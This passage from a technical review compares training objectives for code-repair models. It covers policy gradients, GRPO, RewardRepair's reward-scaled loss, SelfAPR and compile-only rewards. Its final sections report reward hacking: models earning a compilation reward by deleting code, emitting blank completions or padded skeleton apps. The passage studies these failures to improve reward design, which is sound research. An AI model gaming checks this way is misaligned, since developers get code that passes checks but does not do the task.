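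If all eight patches fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small number to it to avoid dividing by zero. *WEAVE* (2026), which trains coding agents with groups of eight, notes that such groups waste their rollouts, and it samples at a temperature of 1.0 to keep the attempts varied.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, handle the opposite case, where all attempts at a bug tend to succeed, by removing very easy bugs from the training set. Their setup also extends GRPO from single patches to agents, so a rollout is a whole session of reading files, editing and compiling. They mask out the compiler messages in the session's text and train only on the tokens the model wrote. They also set the upper clipping limit looser than the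 lower one, which lets good behaviour grow faster than bad behaviour shrinks.

*Failed Rollouts Still Teach* (2026) examines a variant that adds a known correct program to a group when all four of its rollouts fail, so that the group still produces a gradient. The mean reward over the five programs is then 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each failure gets an advantage of -0.50. The update lowers the likelihood of everything the policy wrote, including attempts that were nearly right.

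### Rejection fine-tuning and marginal likelihood

Rejection fine-tuning, the hybrid that applies cross-entropy to the model's own passing patches, is the policy gradient with a 0/1 reward and no baseline. The reward multiplies each patch's gradient, so failed patches contribute nothing and passing patches contribute their ordinary cross-entropy gradient. *STaR* (2022), which trains models on their own successful reasoning, makes this connection. The equivalence is exact only while the samples come from the current policy, so it is approximate in STaR, which reuses each batch for many updates.

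In the example, 60% of the patches that survive the tests are B and 40% are C. Averaging the cross-entropy steps for those patches gives -0.5, +0.3 and +0.2, exactly twice the expected-reward step. The factor of two appears because the average covers only the passing half of the samples. Dividing by the number of passing patches instead of by all the samples therefore changes the objective. Write $s$ for the chance that a sampled patch passes. Then

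$$\nabla \log s = \frac{\nabla s}{s} = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \mid y \text{ passes}\right]$$

*From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) explains where this logarithm comes from. It treats the program as an unseen step between the input and the correct result. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the correct result, summed over all programs that could produce it. With a 0/1 reward, this equals the expected reward, so the two objectives have the same best solution for a single bug. Over many bugs, reinforcement learning maximises the sum of the success rates, while maximum marginal likelihood maximises their product. Success rates of 0.9 and 0.1 on two bugs have the same sum as 0.5 and 0.5, but the products are 0.09 and 0.25, so maximum marginal likelihood favours a model that makes some progress on every bug.

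GRPO falls between the two. Davis and Recht show that, with large groups, dividing by the standard deviation amounts to maximising $2\arcsin\sqrt{s}$. The next table shows how much weight each objective gives to improving a bug's success rate.

| Current success rate | Expected reward | GRPO | Log of expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 1 |

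Because of these weights, it matters how developers combine passing patches in rejection fine-tuning. If they pool all the patches, easy bugs supply most of the training data, as they do in REINFORCE. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) attributes STaR's tendency to neglect the hardest questions to its link to the plain policy gradient. If developers instead average within each bug, the objective comes close to the logarithm. *ANCORA* (2026) shows that a lone success among eight samples then counts eight times as much as in REINFORCE.

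Researchers disagree over whether the logarithm is better. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of these objectives, because a flexible enough model maximises all of them by putting all its probability on correct answers. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports large differences in practice. On image classification, REINFORCE made almost no progress from a low starting success rate, while the logarithmic version came close to ordinary cross-entropy training when it had enough samples. On mathematics problems, models trained with the logarithmic version needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO-trained ones to reach the same chance of at least one right answer. Both can be right, because Davis and Recht's argument concerns a model trained to perfection, and real training stops well short of that. None of these experiments involved repairing code.

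Supervised training on a reference patch is equivalent to maximizing the log of the expected reward when the tests accept only that patch. If the tests accepted only C, the log of the expected reward would be $\log p_\theta(C \mid x)$, which is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed, so it would give the same step as cross-entropy: -0.5, -0.3 and +0.8. The plain expected-reward step would be a fifth of that, because C's probability is 0.2.

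### Programs that pass for the wrong reason

A less strict test raises B, but it can also raise bad patches. If the overfitting patch, `int best = -3;`, had the probability of 0.3 instead, its reward would still be 1. Its logit would still rise by 0.15, faster than the reference patch's, whereas cross-entropy would lower it.

Guu and colleagues trained models to turn English instructions into programs that rearrange objects, such as people in coloured hats and shirts. The only feedback was the correct final arrangement. On average, they found at least 1,600 programs per example that reached this arrangement, and almost none of them captured what the instructions meant. They call a program spurious if it reaches the right arrangement without capturing that meaning.

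A spurious program passes the tests without being correct. If it becomes more likely than the correct program early in training, it is sampled more often, earns more reward and becomes more likely still, so the correct program is sampled less. Even if training could consider every program, each passing program's contribution to the gradient would be proportional to its current probability. A spurious program 100 times as likely as the correct one would receive about 99% of the gradient weight shared between them.

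The logarithm doesn't solve this, because it rescales all the passing programs for an example by the same factor. Guu and colleagues therefore tried giving every passing program equal weight. This raised accuracy on three-instruction sequences in their most complex task from 50.8% to 61.0%, but lowered accuracy on another task from 65.2% to 54.0%. They also point out that the contributions of spurious readings may partly cancel over a large dataset, because those readings follow no consistent pattern, while a correct reading of "yellow hat" works in every example that mentions one. This cancellation may help repair less when one shortcut, such as deleting the code that triggers an error, works on many bugs.

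### Why reward training starts from a supervised model

Suppose the model is much worse at repairing `largest` and gives A a probability of 0.998, and B and C 0.001 each. A cross-entropy step raises C's logit by 0.999, more than before, but the expected-reward step raises it by only about 0.001. The expected-reward step is small because it includes the factor $p_j$, so a patch that the model almost never writes has almost no influence on the average.

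Sampling makes the problem worse, because a group in which every patch fails produces no update. At a success rate of $s$, the chance that at least one patch in a group of eight passes is $1 - (1-s)^8$. This is 99.6% at a success rate of 50%, 7.7% at 1%, and 0.8% at 0.1%. At 0.1%, about 992 groups in every thousand produce no update, so nearly 8,000 runs of the test suite contribute nothing to training. The logarithmic objective would give a rare success a large weight, but only if one is sampled. As Davis and Recht point out, no policy gradient, however sophisticated, can help a model that never produces a correct answer.

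Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove more generally, in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, that for any input, the expected gradient shrinks towards zero as the standard deviation of the reward does, even if the average reward is far from its maximum. A model whose patches all compile and all fail the same tests would therefore be stuck even if compiling earned partial credit. The result also covers PPO. Supervised training doesn't have this problem, because its gradient usually stays large until the loss is close to its minimum.

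They also tested remedies on small language models doing text-generation tasks. A short round of supervised training worked best, while a higher learning rate, a different temperature and a bonus for varied output weren't enough. On some datasets, after supervised training on only 1% of the inputs, reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward that it reached after supervised training on all of them. Apparently the supervised stage only has to make success common enough for the reward to vary.

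Systems for writing and repairing code also begin with supervised training and add rewards later. Le and colleagues trained with cross-entropy for up to ten passes through the data before adding test rewards, then weighted the two losses equally. *BoostAPR* (2026) first trains its repair model on explanations and patches from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, keeping only the patches that pass the full test suite. A general-purpose language model that already fixes some of the training bugs may not need a separate supervised stage, since its earlier training serves the same purpose.

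### An early test on Karel programs

Bunel and colleagues ran one of the first direct comparisons between cross-entropy and an execution reward. Their models wrote whole programs in the robot language Karel rather than repairing existing ones, but the comparison isolates the effect of the objective well. Each task gave the model five pairs of grids, showing the world before and after the program ran, and held back a sixth pair. A program earned a reward of 1 if it was right on all six pairs and 0 otherwise. They trained on either a million example programs or 10,000, and started every reward-trained model from one already trained with cross-entropy.

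They first used REINFORCE with 100 rollouts per task. A model that has already had supervised training is often confident, so many of those rollouts are copies of the same program. As an alternative, they took the 64 most likely programs from a beam search, rescaled their probabilities to sum to 1, and computed the expected reward over that list exactly. This removes sampling noise, but the result is biased because programs outside the list are ignored. With a beam of two in the `largest` example, the list would hold only A and B, with probabilities 0.625 and 0.375. B's logit would rise by 0.23, and C, the reference, would get no direct update.

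Another version maximised the chance that at least one program in a set of five is correct, which is $1 - q^5$, where $q$ is the rescaled probability of an incorrect program. This encourages the model to spread probability across different programs. The last version also rewarded programs that finish in fewer steps. The table gives the percentage of test tasks for which each model's top program was correct, and the percentage for which it matched the reference exactly.

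| Training | Correct, 1 million examples | Exact match | Correct, 10,000 examples | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.91 | 39.94 | 12.58 | 8.93 |
| REINFORCE | 68.39 | 34.74 | 0 | 0 |
| Beam search | 75.72 | 8.21 | 25.28 | 17.63 |
| Beam search, best of five | 76.20 | 31.25 | 23.72 | 16.31 |
| Best of five, with speed bonus | 77.12 | 32.17 | 24.24 | 16.63 |

With a million examples, the beam-search reward raised the share of correct programs by about four percentage points, while the share that exactly matched the reference program fell from 40% to 8%. With 10,000 examples, the same method doubled the success rate. Because a reward can score every program the model tries, rather than relying on a single reference program, the model can learn more from a small dataset.

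REINFORCE did worse than cross-entropy in both settings, and on the small dataset it caused a model that had been solving one task in eight to collapse. Bunel and colleagues don't explain the collapse, but their REINFORCE formula has neither a baseline nor a limit on how far the policy can move, so noisy updates are a plausible cause. Whatever the cause, whether the expected-reward objective helped depended on how they estimated its gradient. Without the supervised stage, reward training never reached high accuracy.

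The advantage also shrank with more candidates per task, and it reversed at 50. With a million examples, at least one of the top 50 programs was correct for 86.37% of tasks after cross-entropy training, against 83.49% after beam-search reward training. The reward-trained model's top programs were variations on one solution that differed only in useless moves, such as a left turn followed by a right turn. The best-of-five objective raised the figure to 85.86%, recovering most of the loss.

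## Does scaling cross-entropy by execution results work?

RewardRepair, by Ye and colleagues, brings compiler and test results into the loss by multiplying the cross-entropy by a number that depends on how well the model's own patch did. The reference patch remains the target, and the method doesn't use a policy gradient. The full system repaired slightly more bugs than the same model without this step. It is doubtful that the reward caused the improvement, because the multiplier never changes which patch the model learns to write, and the published comparison doesn't separate the reward from the extra training that came with it.

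### Two training phases and four checks

The first phase, which Ye and colleagues call syntactic training, is ordinary cross-entropy on about 3.5 million bug-fix pairs. The second, semantic training, alternates with further rounds of the first and uses 123 bugs from Bears, a collection of Java bugs that researchers can rebuild and run. For each of these bugs, the model generates several candidates by beam search, and every candidate goes through four checks in order, stopping at the first one it fails:

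1. Does the patch differ from the buggy code? Repair models often return the faulty line unchanged, because buggy code usually differs from correct code by only a few tokens and copying it is the most probable output.
2. Does the patched program compile?
3. Does it pass the tests that the project's developers wrote?
4. Does it pass a second set of tests, which a tool generated from the reference patch?

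The last check is meant to catch overfitting patches. A test generator runs the correctly patched program on many inputs and saves each result as a test. For the `largest` method, it might try {-10, -20} and record -10. The overfitting patch `int best = -3;` returns -3 on that input, so it fails this test, although it passed both of the developer's tests.

Generated tests record everything the reference does, including unintended behavior. If the reference crashes on an empty array, a test generated from that input expects a crash, and the `Integer.MIN_VALUE` patch fails it by returning a number. Ye and colleagues therefore call a patch that passes all four checks only "likely correct". These tests also require a reference patch, so they can be used in training but not to check patches for new bugs.

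The furthest point a patch reaches sets its reward, $R$, and the training loss is

$$L_{\text{RewardRepair}} = (1 - R) \times L$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy against the reference patch.

| Result for the generated patch | Reward | Loss multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the buggy code | -0.4 | 1.4 |
| Doesn't compile | -0.2 | 1.2 |
| Compiles, fails a developer's test | 0.2 | 0.8 |
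| Passes the developers' tests, fails a generated one | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Passes everything | 0.6 | 0.4 |

### What the multiplier does to a training step

The reward comes from a compiler and a test run, so it is a constant as far as the gradient is concerned:

$$\nabla\left[(1-R)\,L\right] = (1-R)\,\nabla L$$

Since $R$ is always below 1, the factor is always positive. Every step therefore goes in the same direction as a cross-entropy step, towards the reference patch, and the reward affects only the size of the step.

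Take the three patches A, B and C for `largest`, where A doesn't compile, B works and C is the reference. The cross-entropy step on their logits was -0.5, -0.3 and +0.8. (Suppose that the generated tests leave out the empty array, so that B passes everything.)

| Patch generated | Multiplier | Step for A | Step for B | Step for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | -0.60 | -0.36 | +0.96 |
| B | 0.4 | -0.20 | -0.12 | +0.32 |
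| C | 0.4 | -0.20 | -0.12 | +0.32 |
| Average over the model's samples | 0.8 | -0.40 | -0.24 | +0.64 |

When the model writes B, a correct patch that earns the highest reward, training still makes B less likely. Averaged over the patches the model would write, the update is the plain cross-entropy update at 80% of its usual size, whereas the expected-reward step raised B by 0.15. The method therefore doesn't solve program aliasing, though it reduces the penalty on correct alternatives by 60%.

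Ye and colleagues describe the extreme case similarly. As the reward approaches 1, the loss approaches zero, which they take to mean that the patch is probably right and the network should stay as it is. Good patches therefore change the network little, and the scheme can't reinforce them unless they match the reference. Using the model's own patch as the target wouldn't fix this by itself, because $1-R$ is largest for the worst patches, so training would imitate those most strongly. A policy gradient uses the model's patch as the target and also makes the weight grow with the reward.

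Scaling doesn't even correct the order of the losses in Math-11, the example that motivated the method. The original losses are 0.1157 for the non-compiling patch and 0.4224 for the correct one. Multiplying them by 1.2 and 0.4 respectively gives about 0.139 and 0.169, so the non-compiling patch still has the lower loss. To reverse the order, the first multiplier would have to be more than 3.65 times the second, but it is only three times as large.

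An earlier preprint of the paper used different rewards, which give multipliers of 0.8 and 0.2. The losses are then 0.093 and 0.084, with the correct patch slightly lower. The preprint's claim that the new loss would solve the Math-11 case is true for its own reward values but not for the published ones. The order of the losses matters less than it seems, because a smaller loss here means a smaller correction after the model writes that patch, and in both versions the correction moves the model toward the developer's `-0.5 * dim`.

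The multiplier adds some information that plain cross-entropy lacks. It separates the `.5` and `d` models, which both had a loss of 0.693 on Math-11. The `.5` model's patches always pass, so its loss falls to 0.277. Half of the `d` model's patches don't compile, so its loss averages 0.555 and its corrections are twice as large. Both models still learn the same thing, however, and the `.5` model needlessly loses some of its probability on `.5`.

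With many bugs in training, unequal step lengths can also change the overall direction. When the model's patch for a bug doesn't compile, the bug's gradient is three times as large as it would be if the patch passed everything, so training concentrates on the bugs the model can't yet handle. This is close to the opposite of a policy gradient, which provides no learning signal for a bug when all the rollouts fail. RewardRepair can take its longest steps on those bugs because the reference patch provides a direction. This helps a model that rarely succeeds, but plain cross-entropy has the same advantage because it also uses a reference patch.

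Giving failed patches the largest loss weight is risky. The loss compares tokens position by position, so once a patch departs from the reference, the later targets may no longer fit. When a patch goes wrong early and doesn't compile, the 1.2 multiplier increases the loss from those bad targets as well as from the good ones.

This loss also can't teach a strategy that developers don't use, such as writing a calculation out in full when it's unclear whether the helper function is named `size()` or `length()`. The training target is still a call to the helper, no matter how often the call breaks the build.

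### The measured gain

The published ablation compares the full system with one that has only the syntactic phase. Of 901 bugs from four benchmarks, the syntactic-only system correctly repaired 193 (21.4%) and the full system 207 (23.0%). Of the 207, 90 are from Defects4J, 97 from Bugs.jar (another set of real Java bugs), and 20 from QuixBugs. Ye and colleagues also report that 121 of these bugs had no earlier repair in the literature, but most of those repairs must come from the syntactic model, since the second phase added a net 14.

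The ablation reports the number of correct repairs but not how many patches compile without the semantic phase. This is an odd omission, since compilable patches are the first advantage claimed for the method. The preprint reports this compilation figure for a different set-up, in which the semantic phase used 34 bugs from QuixBugs. The test covered 124 Defects4J bugs with 50 candidate patches each, or 6,200 patches in all.

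| Patches out of 6,200 | After syntactic training | After semantic training |
|---|---|---|
| Different from the buggy code | 5,783 | 5,984 |
| Compilable | 1,217 (20%) | 1,591 (26%) |
| Plausible | 40 | 130 |
| Correct | 32 | 73 |

These gains are much larger than those in the final paper. Correct patches rose from 32 to 73. The 73 patches fixed 43 bugs, while the earlier 32 can't have fixed more than 32, so at least 11 more of the 124 bugs had a correct patch, compared with 14 more of 901 in the published version. The published system had more varied text pairs in its first phase, so the second phase may add less when the first is more effective, but too much else changed between the versions to be sure.

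One of the preprint's examples is Mockito-26, a bug in a Java testing library that the model repaired only after semantic training. The faulty line registers `0` as the default value for the type `double`, and the developer's fix changes it to `0D`, which makes it a `double`. The model wrote `0d`, which means the same. Ye and colleagues explain that a one-character difference produces little cross-entropy loss, so ordinary training barely corrects it, even though the difference in execution is large. This explanation is partly right, because averaging over a long line dilutes the loss from one token. But cross-entropy depends on a token's probability, not its length, so a confident mistake over one character can still produce a large loss. Ye and colleagues also doubled the loss whenever the model returned the buggy code unchanged, which is the most likely mistake on a bug like this one.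 That larger penalty for copying could have helped even if the tests contributed nothing.

Another result in the preprint fits the arithmetic above better than it fits the paper's own interpretation. Cross-entropy on 4,109 held-out patches had levelled off after eight passes of syntactic training, then fell again when semantic training began. Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that execution reveals new ways to improve the network, but further cross-entropy training would also be expected to lower the loss. A reward that taught the model to accept alternatives to the reference would be more likely to raise the loss or leave it unchanged. In Bunel and colleagues' Karel experiment, for example, reward training made exact matches much rarer.

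### Was it the reward or the extra training?

The semantic phase changes several things besides the reward. The model trains for longer and on 123 new bugs, all from projects that build and have working tests. It also trains against several of its own candidates for each bug. Running the same phase on the same 123 bugs with $R$ fixed at zero, which turns the loss back into plain cross-entropy, would isolate the effect of the reward. The published ablation doesn't include this run. It also has no repeated runs with different random seeds, so it isn't clear how much of a 14-bug difference would remain after retraining.

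Ye and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that 123 new examples are too few to explain the gain on their own, given that the model had already seen 3.5 million. That is about one new example for every 28,500 old ones, and it's hard to imagine that shuffling the new bugs into the old data would have changed anything.

But the model trains on the new bugs in a separate phase, late in the process, and beam search multiplies the training examples from each bug. In the preprint, five candidates per bug over seven passes made each reference patch a training target 35 times. Fine-tuning on a small set can change a model's behaviour disproportionately, particularly if the small set is cleaner than the large one.

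The 123 executable bugs were probably cleaner training data than the text pairs. More than 3.2 million of the text pairs came from CoCoNut, an earlier repair system. In *Benchmarking and Categorizing the Performance of Neural Program Repair Systems for Java*, Zhong, Li and colleagues found that nearly a third of the CoCoNut collection consists of duplicates and of pairs in which the "fix" changes nothing. Pairs with no change train a model to copy the buggy line. The executable bugs can't include such pairs, because a test has to fail before the fix and pass after it. So even plain cross-entropy on these bugs might have reduced copying and produced more working patches.

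The reward may still have had an effect. The unequal step lengths could help by concentrating training on difficult bugs, or by acting as a better learning rate. Two more controls would distinguish these explanations. One would give every patch the same multiplier, set to the average that the real rewards produce. The other would keep the real multipliers but shuffle them among the patches. If the true rewards beat both controls over several runs, the improvement could be credited to the compiler and test results. With only 123 bugs to train on, these experiments would take fairly little compute.

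### The comparison with CURE

The paper's main evidence on compilability is a comparison with a different system, CURE, a neural repair model trained by cross-entropy. CURE tries to get more compilable patches during beam search by ruling out identifiers that aren't valid at that point in the program and favouring patches of about the same length as the buggy code. Among the top 30 candidates, 45.3% of RewardRepair's patches compiled, against 39% of CURE's. Among the top 100, the figures were 37.5% and 28%.

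In *Benchmarking Automated Program Repair* (2024), Ouyang, Yang and Zhang reproduced the gap in compilation rates between RewardRepair and CURE. They ran twelve repair tools on one machine with the same 140 single-line Defects4J bugs, using 100 candidates per bug for each learned model. RewardRepair's compilation rate was 9 percentage points higher than CURE's, almost exactly the difference in the original paper.

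| System | How it tries to get patches to compile | Compilable rate |
|---|---|---|
| TBar | Fills in hand-written repair templates | 61.2% |
| SelfAPR | Trains on broken versions of the project's own code | 40.5% |
| RewardRepair | Scales the loss by compiler and test results | 35.3% |
| Recoder | Chooses identifiers that fit the context | 31.9% |
| CURE | Pretrains on code and filters the beam search | 26.3% |

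TBar, which uses no learning, has the highest rate, though it could run for up to five hours per bug instead of stopping at 100 candidates. SelfAPR, the best learned system, doesn't use a reward. RewardRepair's lead over CURE is harder to explain, because the two differ in architecture, tokenizer, training data and search as well as in the loss.

The remaining errors give some idea of how much these other differences matter. Ouyang and colleagues also made 1,700 artificial bugs by changing single operators, literals or conditions in working programs, and sorted the compile errors in the patches for these bugs by type. The table shows the counts for several common types.

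| Compiler message | RewardRepair | CURE | SelfAPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot find symbol | 33,749 | 16,048 | 27,719 |
| Something "expected", such as a bracket | 11,272 | 19,183 | 21,294 |
| Illegal start of expression | 9,998 | 19,737 | 12,136 |
| Not a statement | 7,234 | 2,683 | 3,285 |
| Incompatible types | 3,027 | 3,587 | 2,157 |
| Unclosed character literal | 331 | 16,018 | 903 |

RewardRepair most often fails by using a name that the compiler can't find, which was also the most common failure in the paper's own sample. CURE makes less than half as many of these errors, presumably because it filters identifiers. RewardRepair does better than CURE on syntax, but 42% of the errors among its ten most common types are still syntactic, even though one training phase penalised every patch the compiler rejected.

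The last row looks like the result of a fault in how CURE and CoCoNut process text. CURE produced 16,018 patches with an unclosed quotation mark and CoCoNut produced 42,373, while every other system produced fewer than a thousand. If all of these CURE patches had compiled, its compilation rate on the artificial bugs would have been 43.4% instead of 33.9%. That would have closed about two thirds of the gap with RewardRepair, which reached 47.7%. This is an upper limit, because some of those patches surely had other errors, but it shows that much of a difference between systems could come from something unrelated to the training objective.

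According to the notes in *RewardRepair*, the code repository of the research group ASSERT-KTH, many of RewardRepair's patches failed to compile because of a stray space inside an operator, such as `> =` for `>=`, so the true compilable rate should be higher than the published one. Adding the operators to the model's vocabulary or cleaning up its output, as the notes suggest, would be a simple fix. The problem persisted even though the compiler's result was part of the loss. The multiplier can signal that something is wrong with a patch, but only the reference patch shows what to write instead, and RewardRepair's loss compares tokens, not finished source text.

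Duplicates complicate the comparison further. On the artificial bugs, Ouyang and colleagues found that 22% of RewardRepair's patches repeated an earlier patch for the same bug, while CURE's almost never did. The compilable rate counts each repeat again. Without duplicates, RewardRepair's rate could be between 33% and 61%, depending on how many of them compiled. The low end is slightly below CURE's 33.9%. RewardRepair also returned the buggy code unchanged at least once for 87% of the artificial bugs, the highest share of any system in the study. The largest penalty in its loss was supposed to prevent this, but the effect is small because only 2.4% of its patches were unchanged code.

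Training data can also change how systems rank. Ouyang and colleagues tested the published models on the 140 real bugs. RewardRepair correctly patched 45, and SequenceR, an older system trained on only 35,578 pairs, correctly patched 27. Zhong and colleagues retrained nine systems on the same 144,641 pairs and tested them on 391 bugs. SequenceR then fixed 65, RewardRepair 62, and a fine-tuned CodeT5 73. The shared dataset contains code and commit information but no builds or tests, so RewardRepair was probably retrained without its reward phase, and the result can't be counted as evidence against the reward. It does suggest that much of the published RewardRepair's advantage over SequenceR came from having about a hundred times as much training data.

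### Using execution to make the data

*SelfAPR* (Ye, Martinez and colleagues, 2022), the learned system with the highest compilable rate in that comparison, comes from some of the same people. It adds compiler and test results to the training examples and leaves the loss unchanged. The method takes an old, working version of the project being repaired and damages it in a controlled way, for example by swapping an operator, deleting a statement or replacing a variable. It then compiles the damaged program and runs its tests. If something fails, the damaged code and the error message become the input, and the original code becomes the target for ordinary cross-entropy training.

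Breaking working code produced 1,039,873 examples from 17 projects, about 631,000 with compile errors and 409,000 with failing tests. RewardRepair's reward phase had 123 bugs because real bugs with a working build are scarce. Generated bugs avoid this scarcity, and each comes with a reference patch because the program was known to be correct before it was broken.

Training on a project's own earlier code also helps with names that are missing from other projects. The Defects4J bug Closure-113 needs the expression `requiresLevel.isOn()`, which hardly any other project contains. SelfAPR trained on similar code in a version of the same project from three years earlier and repaired the bug, which no previous neural system had done. A reward computed on other projects' bugs can discourage a model from inventing names, but it doesn't supply the right one.

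With the fault location given, SelfAPR repaired 110 of 818 Defects4J bugs with 50 candidate patches per bug, while RewardRepair repaired 87 with 200. The comparison isn't quite fair, because SelfAPR trains on earlier versions of the test projects. On the older part of Defects4J, this project-specific training accounts for 20 of SelfAPR's 65 repairs, and the remaining 45 are close to RewardRepair's 44. In the independent rerun, Ouyang and colleagues found that SelfAPR correctly repaired 40 of the 140 single-line bugs and RewardRepair 45. About 40% of SelfAPR's patches for the artificial bugs were duplicates, so duplication may inflate its compilable rate even more than it does RewardRepair's.

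The two systems are therefore roughly equal at repairing bugs. SelfAPR achieved this with a standard loss, but it needed far more compiling and testing, with more than a million runs before training began. For a developer who has a test suite and a reference patch for each training bug, these results give little reason to prefer reward-scaled cross-entropy to ordinary cross-entropy on well-chosen examples.

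## Does rewarding compilation alone give better repairs?

Rewarding a model for patches that compile usually produces more of them. Whether it also produces more repairs depends on how easily the model can write patches that compile without fixing the bug. In the clearest experiment so far, training with compilation as the only reward raised the share of patches that compiled to 97%, but fewer than 1% of the patches fixed the bug.

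### Why use the compiler as a reward?

A compiler needs no tests and gives the same result every time for the same code. Compiling also takes less computation than a test run, which has to compile the program first. Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, adds that compilers and the language servers behind code editors already work out which names and types are valid, while coding agents often guess. Zhang proposes a reward for each tool call that depends partly on how the compiler's error messages change, so an agent could receive some reward before the whole program compiles.

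A patch can compile and still be wrong. Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Let Execution Do the Teaching*, describe two faulty C++ programs for cleaning up phone numbers. One doesn't compile because a variable and a method share a name. The other compiles but accepts numbers whose middle three digits start with 1, which the task forbids. A compile-only reward would score the second program as highly as a correct one.

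For many bugs this reward is useless because the faulty code already compiles. A model could return the faulty `largest` method unchanged and receive the full reward. Compile-only training therefore makes sense mainly for bugs that break the build, and even then the model can earn the reward without repairing the code. Suppose the faulty line is `int best = number[0];`. Correcting the name to `numbers` fixes the build, but so does writing `int best = 0;` or replacing the method body with `return 0;`. All three earn the same reward, so the policy gradient most strongly reinforces whichever one the model already writes most often. The stub also works for almost any method, so training can reinforce it on every bug, whereas the correct name is different each time.

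### Punctuation only: RLAssist

One solution is to allow only edits that can't do much damage. RLAssist, which Gupta, Kanade and Shevade (2018) introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Programming Language Correction*, repairs syntax errors in beginners' C programs. It moves a cursor one token to the right or one line down, and it can insert, delete or replace only semicolons, commas, periods, parentheses and braces. It receives a reward of 1 when the program compiles and 0.045 for an edit that removes at least one error. The penalty is 0.005 for each step and 0.025 for each edit. The system rejects any edit that adds errors.

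RLAssist can edit only punctuation, so it can't delete a troublesome statement or write a stub. This makes a successful compilation much closer to a real fix, but doesn't guarantee one. If a loop is missing its closing brace, the program will often compile with the brace in any of several places, each of which puts different statements inside the loop.

RLAssist got 26.6% of 6,975 student programs to compile, compared with 23.3% for DeepFix, a supervised system. Gupta and colleagues count a program as fixed if it compiles, so these figures don't show how many programs did what the student intended. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because DeepFix differs in other ways. It rewrites whole lines and stops at the first one it can't fix, and Gupta and colleagues give both as reasons for its lower score.

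RLAssist also trained on demonstrations, correct sequences of edits for a tenth of its training programs. Without them, it had made no progress after 1.5 million attempts, because the penalty for editing limited it to about five edits per attempt, too few to learn from. When Gupta and colleagues removed that penalty, it matched DeepFix without demonstrations.

Later systems achieved much higher repair rates with other methods. *Automatic Syntax Error Repair for Discrete Controller Synthesis using Large Language Model* (2025) lists full-repair rates on the DeepFix benchmark of 68% for DrRepair, which reads the compiler's error messages, and 78.8% for Iaso, which combines several specialised correctors.

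### Blank programs: CompCoder

A model that writes free text has more ways to earn a compilation reward without writing correct code. *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents CompCoder, which completes Python functions whose last 25 tokens are missing. Training starts with cross-entropy on a model called CodeGPT, then uses PPO with a reward of +1 if the finished program compiles and -1 if it doesn't.

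Wang and colleagues point out that a string of spaces satisfies the compiler. This works when the given part of a function already compiles. They add a KL penalty for drifting from the cross-entropy model. With a coefficient $\beta$ of 0.1, for example, a blank completion that had become 100 times as likely as it was under that model would have 0.46 subtracted from its reward. This discourages blank output but doesn't rule it out. Wang and colleagues also set a minimum length and counted blank output as a failure.

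They then added a discriminator to the model. This small classifier predicts whether the compiler will accept a program. It learns from the model's own candidates, labelled by the compiler, and this training also updates the model's weights. When the system is in use, the discriminator also picks the most promising candidate.

| Version of the model | Compilable rate | Text similarity to the reference |
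|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 46.84% | 64.47 |
| With discriminator training | 64.88% | 65.46 |
| With compile reward | 76.48% | 64.71 |
| With both | 83.14% | 64.43 |
| With both, and the discriminator choosing | 94.48% | 64.53 |

The compilable rate doubled while text similarity hardly changed. Similarity is a poor guide to whether code works, and Wang and colleagues ran no tests, so their results don't show how many more programs were correct. They acknowledge that compiling doesn't guarantee correctness.

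The last 11 points come from choosing among candidates, which a developer could do more reliably by compiling each one. Python is also an easy case because its compiler checks little beyond syntax. It would accept `number[0]` even if no variable called `number` existed, and the error would appear only when the program ran. The 94% therefore isn't comparable to RewardRepair's 45% on Java bugs.

### More compilable patches, almost no repairs

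In *CCrepairBench*, Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2025) measured compilation and repair separately. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to fix compile errors in short C++ programs, then used a much larger language model to classify each patch as a genuine fix, a deletion of the offending code, an excessive change, or an invalid fix.

| Training | Patches that compile | Genuine fixes, according to the judge |
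|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 49.9% |
| Cross-entropy on repairs by a larger model | 75.2% | 62.1% |
| Compile-only reward | 97.0% | 0.9% |
| Reward that requires a genuine fix | 81.9% | 70.8% |

After training with the compile-only reward, 96% of the model's successful compilations came from deleting code. Before training, the model had made genuine fixes about half the time, so the reward made it worse at repair.

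In the last row, a patch earns 0.5 if the judge calls it a genuine fix, plus another 0.5 if it also compiles. Any other patch earns nothing. Training with this reward beat supervised training on both measures, but the same judge was used for the reward and for the final count of genuine fixes, so the margin in genuine fixes may partly reflect the model learning what that judge accepts.

Sun and colleagues also had five experts classify 100 patches. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judge scored 0.60 against the experts' most common answer, and the experts scored 0.59 against one another. The judge was therefore about as reliable as a single expert, but the experts often disagreed. That leaves some doubt about the 8.7-point lead over supervised training, but the collapse to 0.9% is far too large for classification errors to explain.

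Something similar happens when models write new programs. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *BoT-GRPO*, trained a small model to write web apps with rewards from a compiler and a linter, which flags common coding mistakes. About 74% of the apps compiled, but the model had learned to write a minimal skeleton padded with filler, and the pages were blank. Adding a language model that read the code and graded whether it did the task restored the gains in quality.

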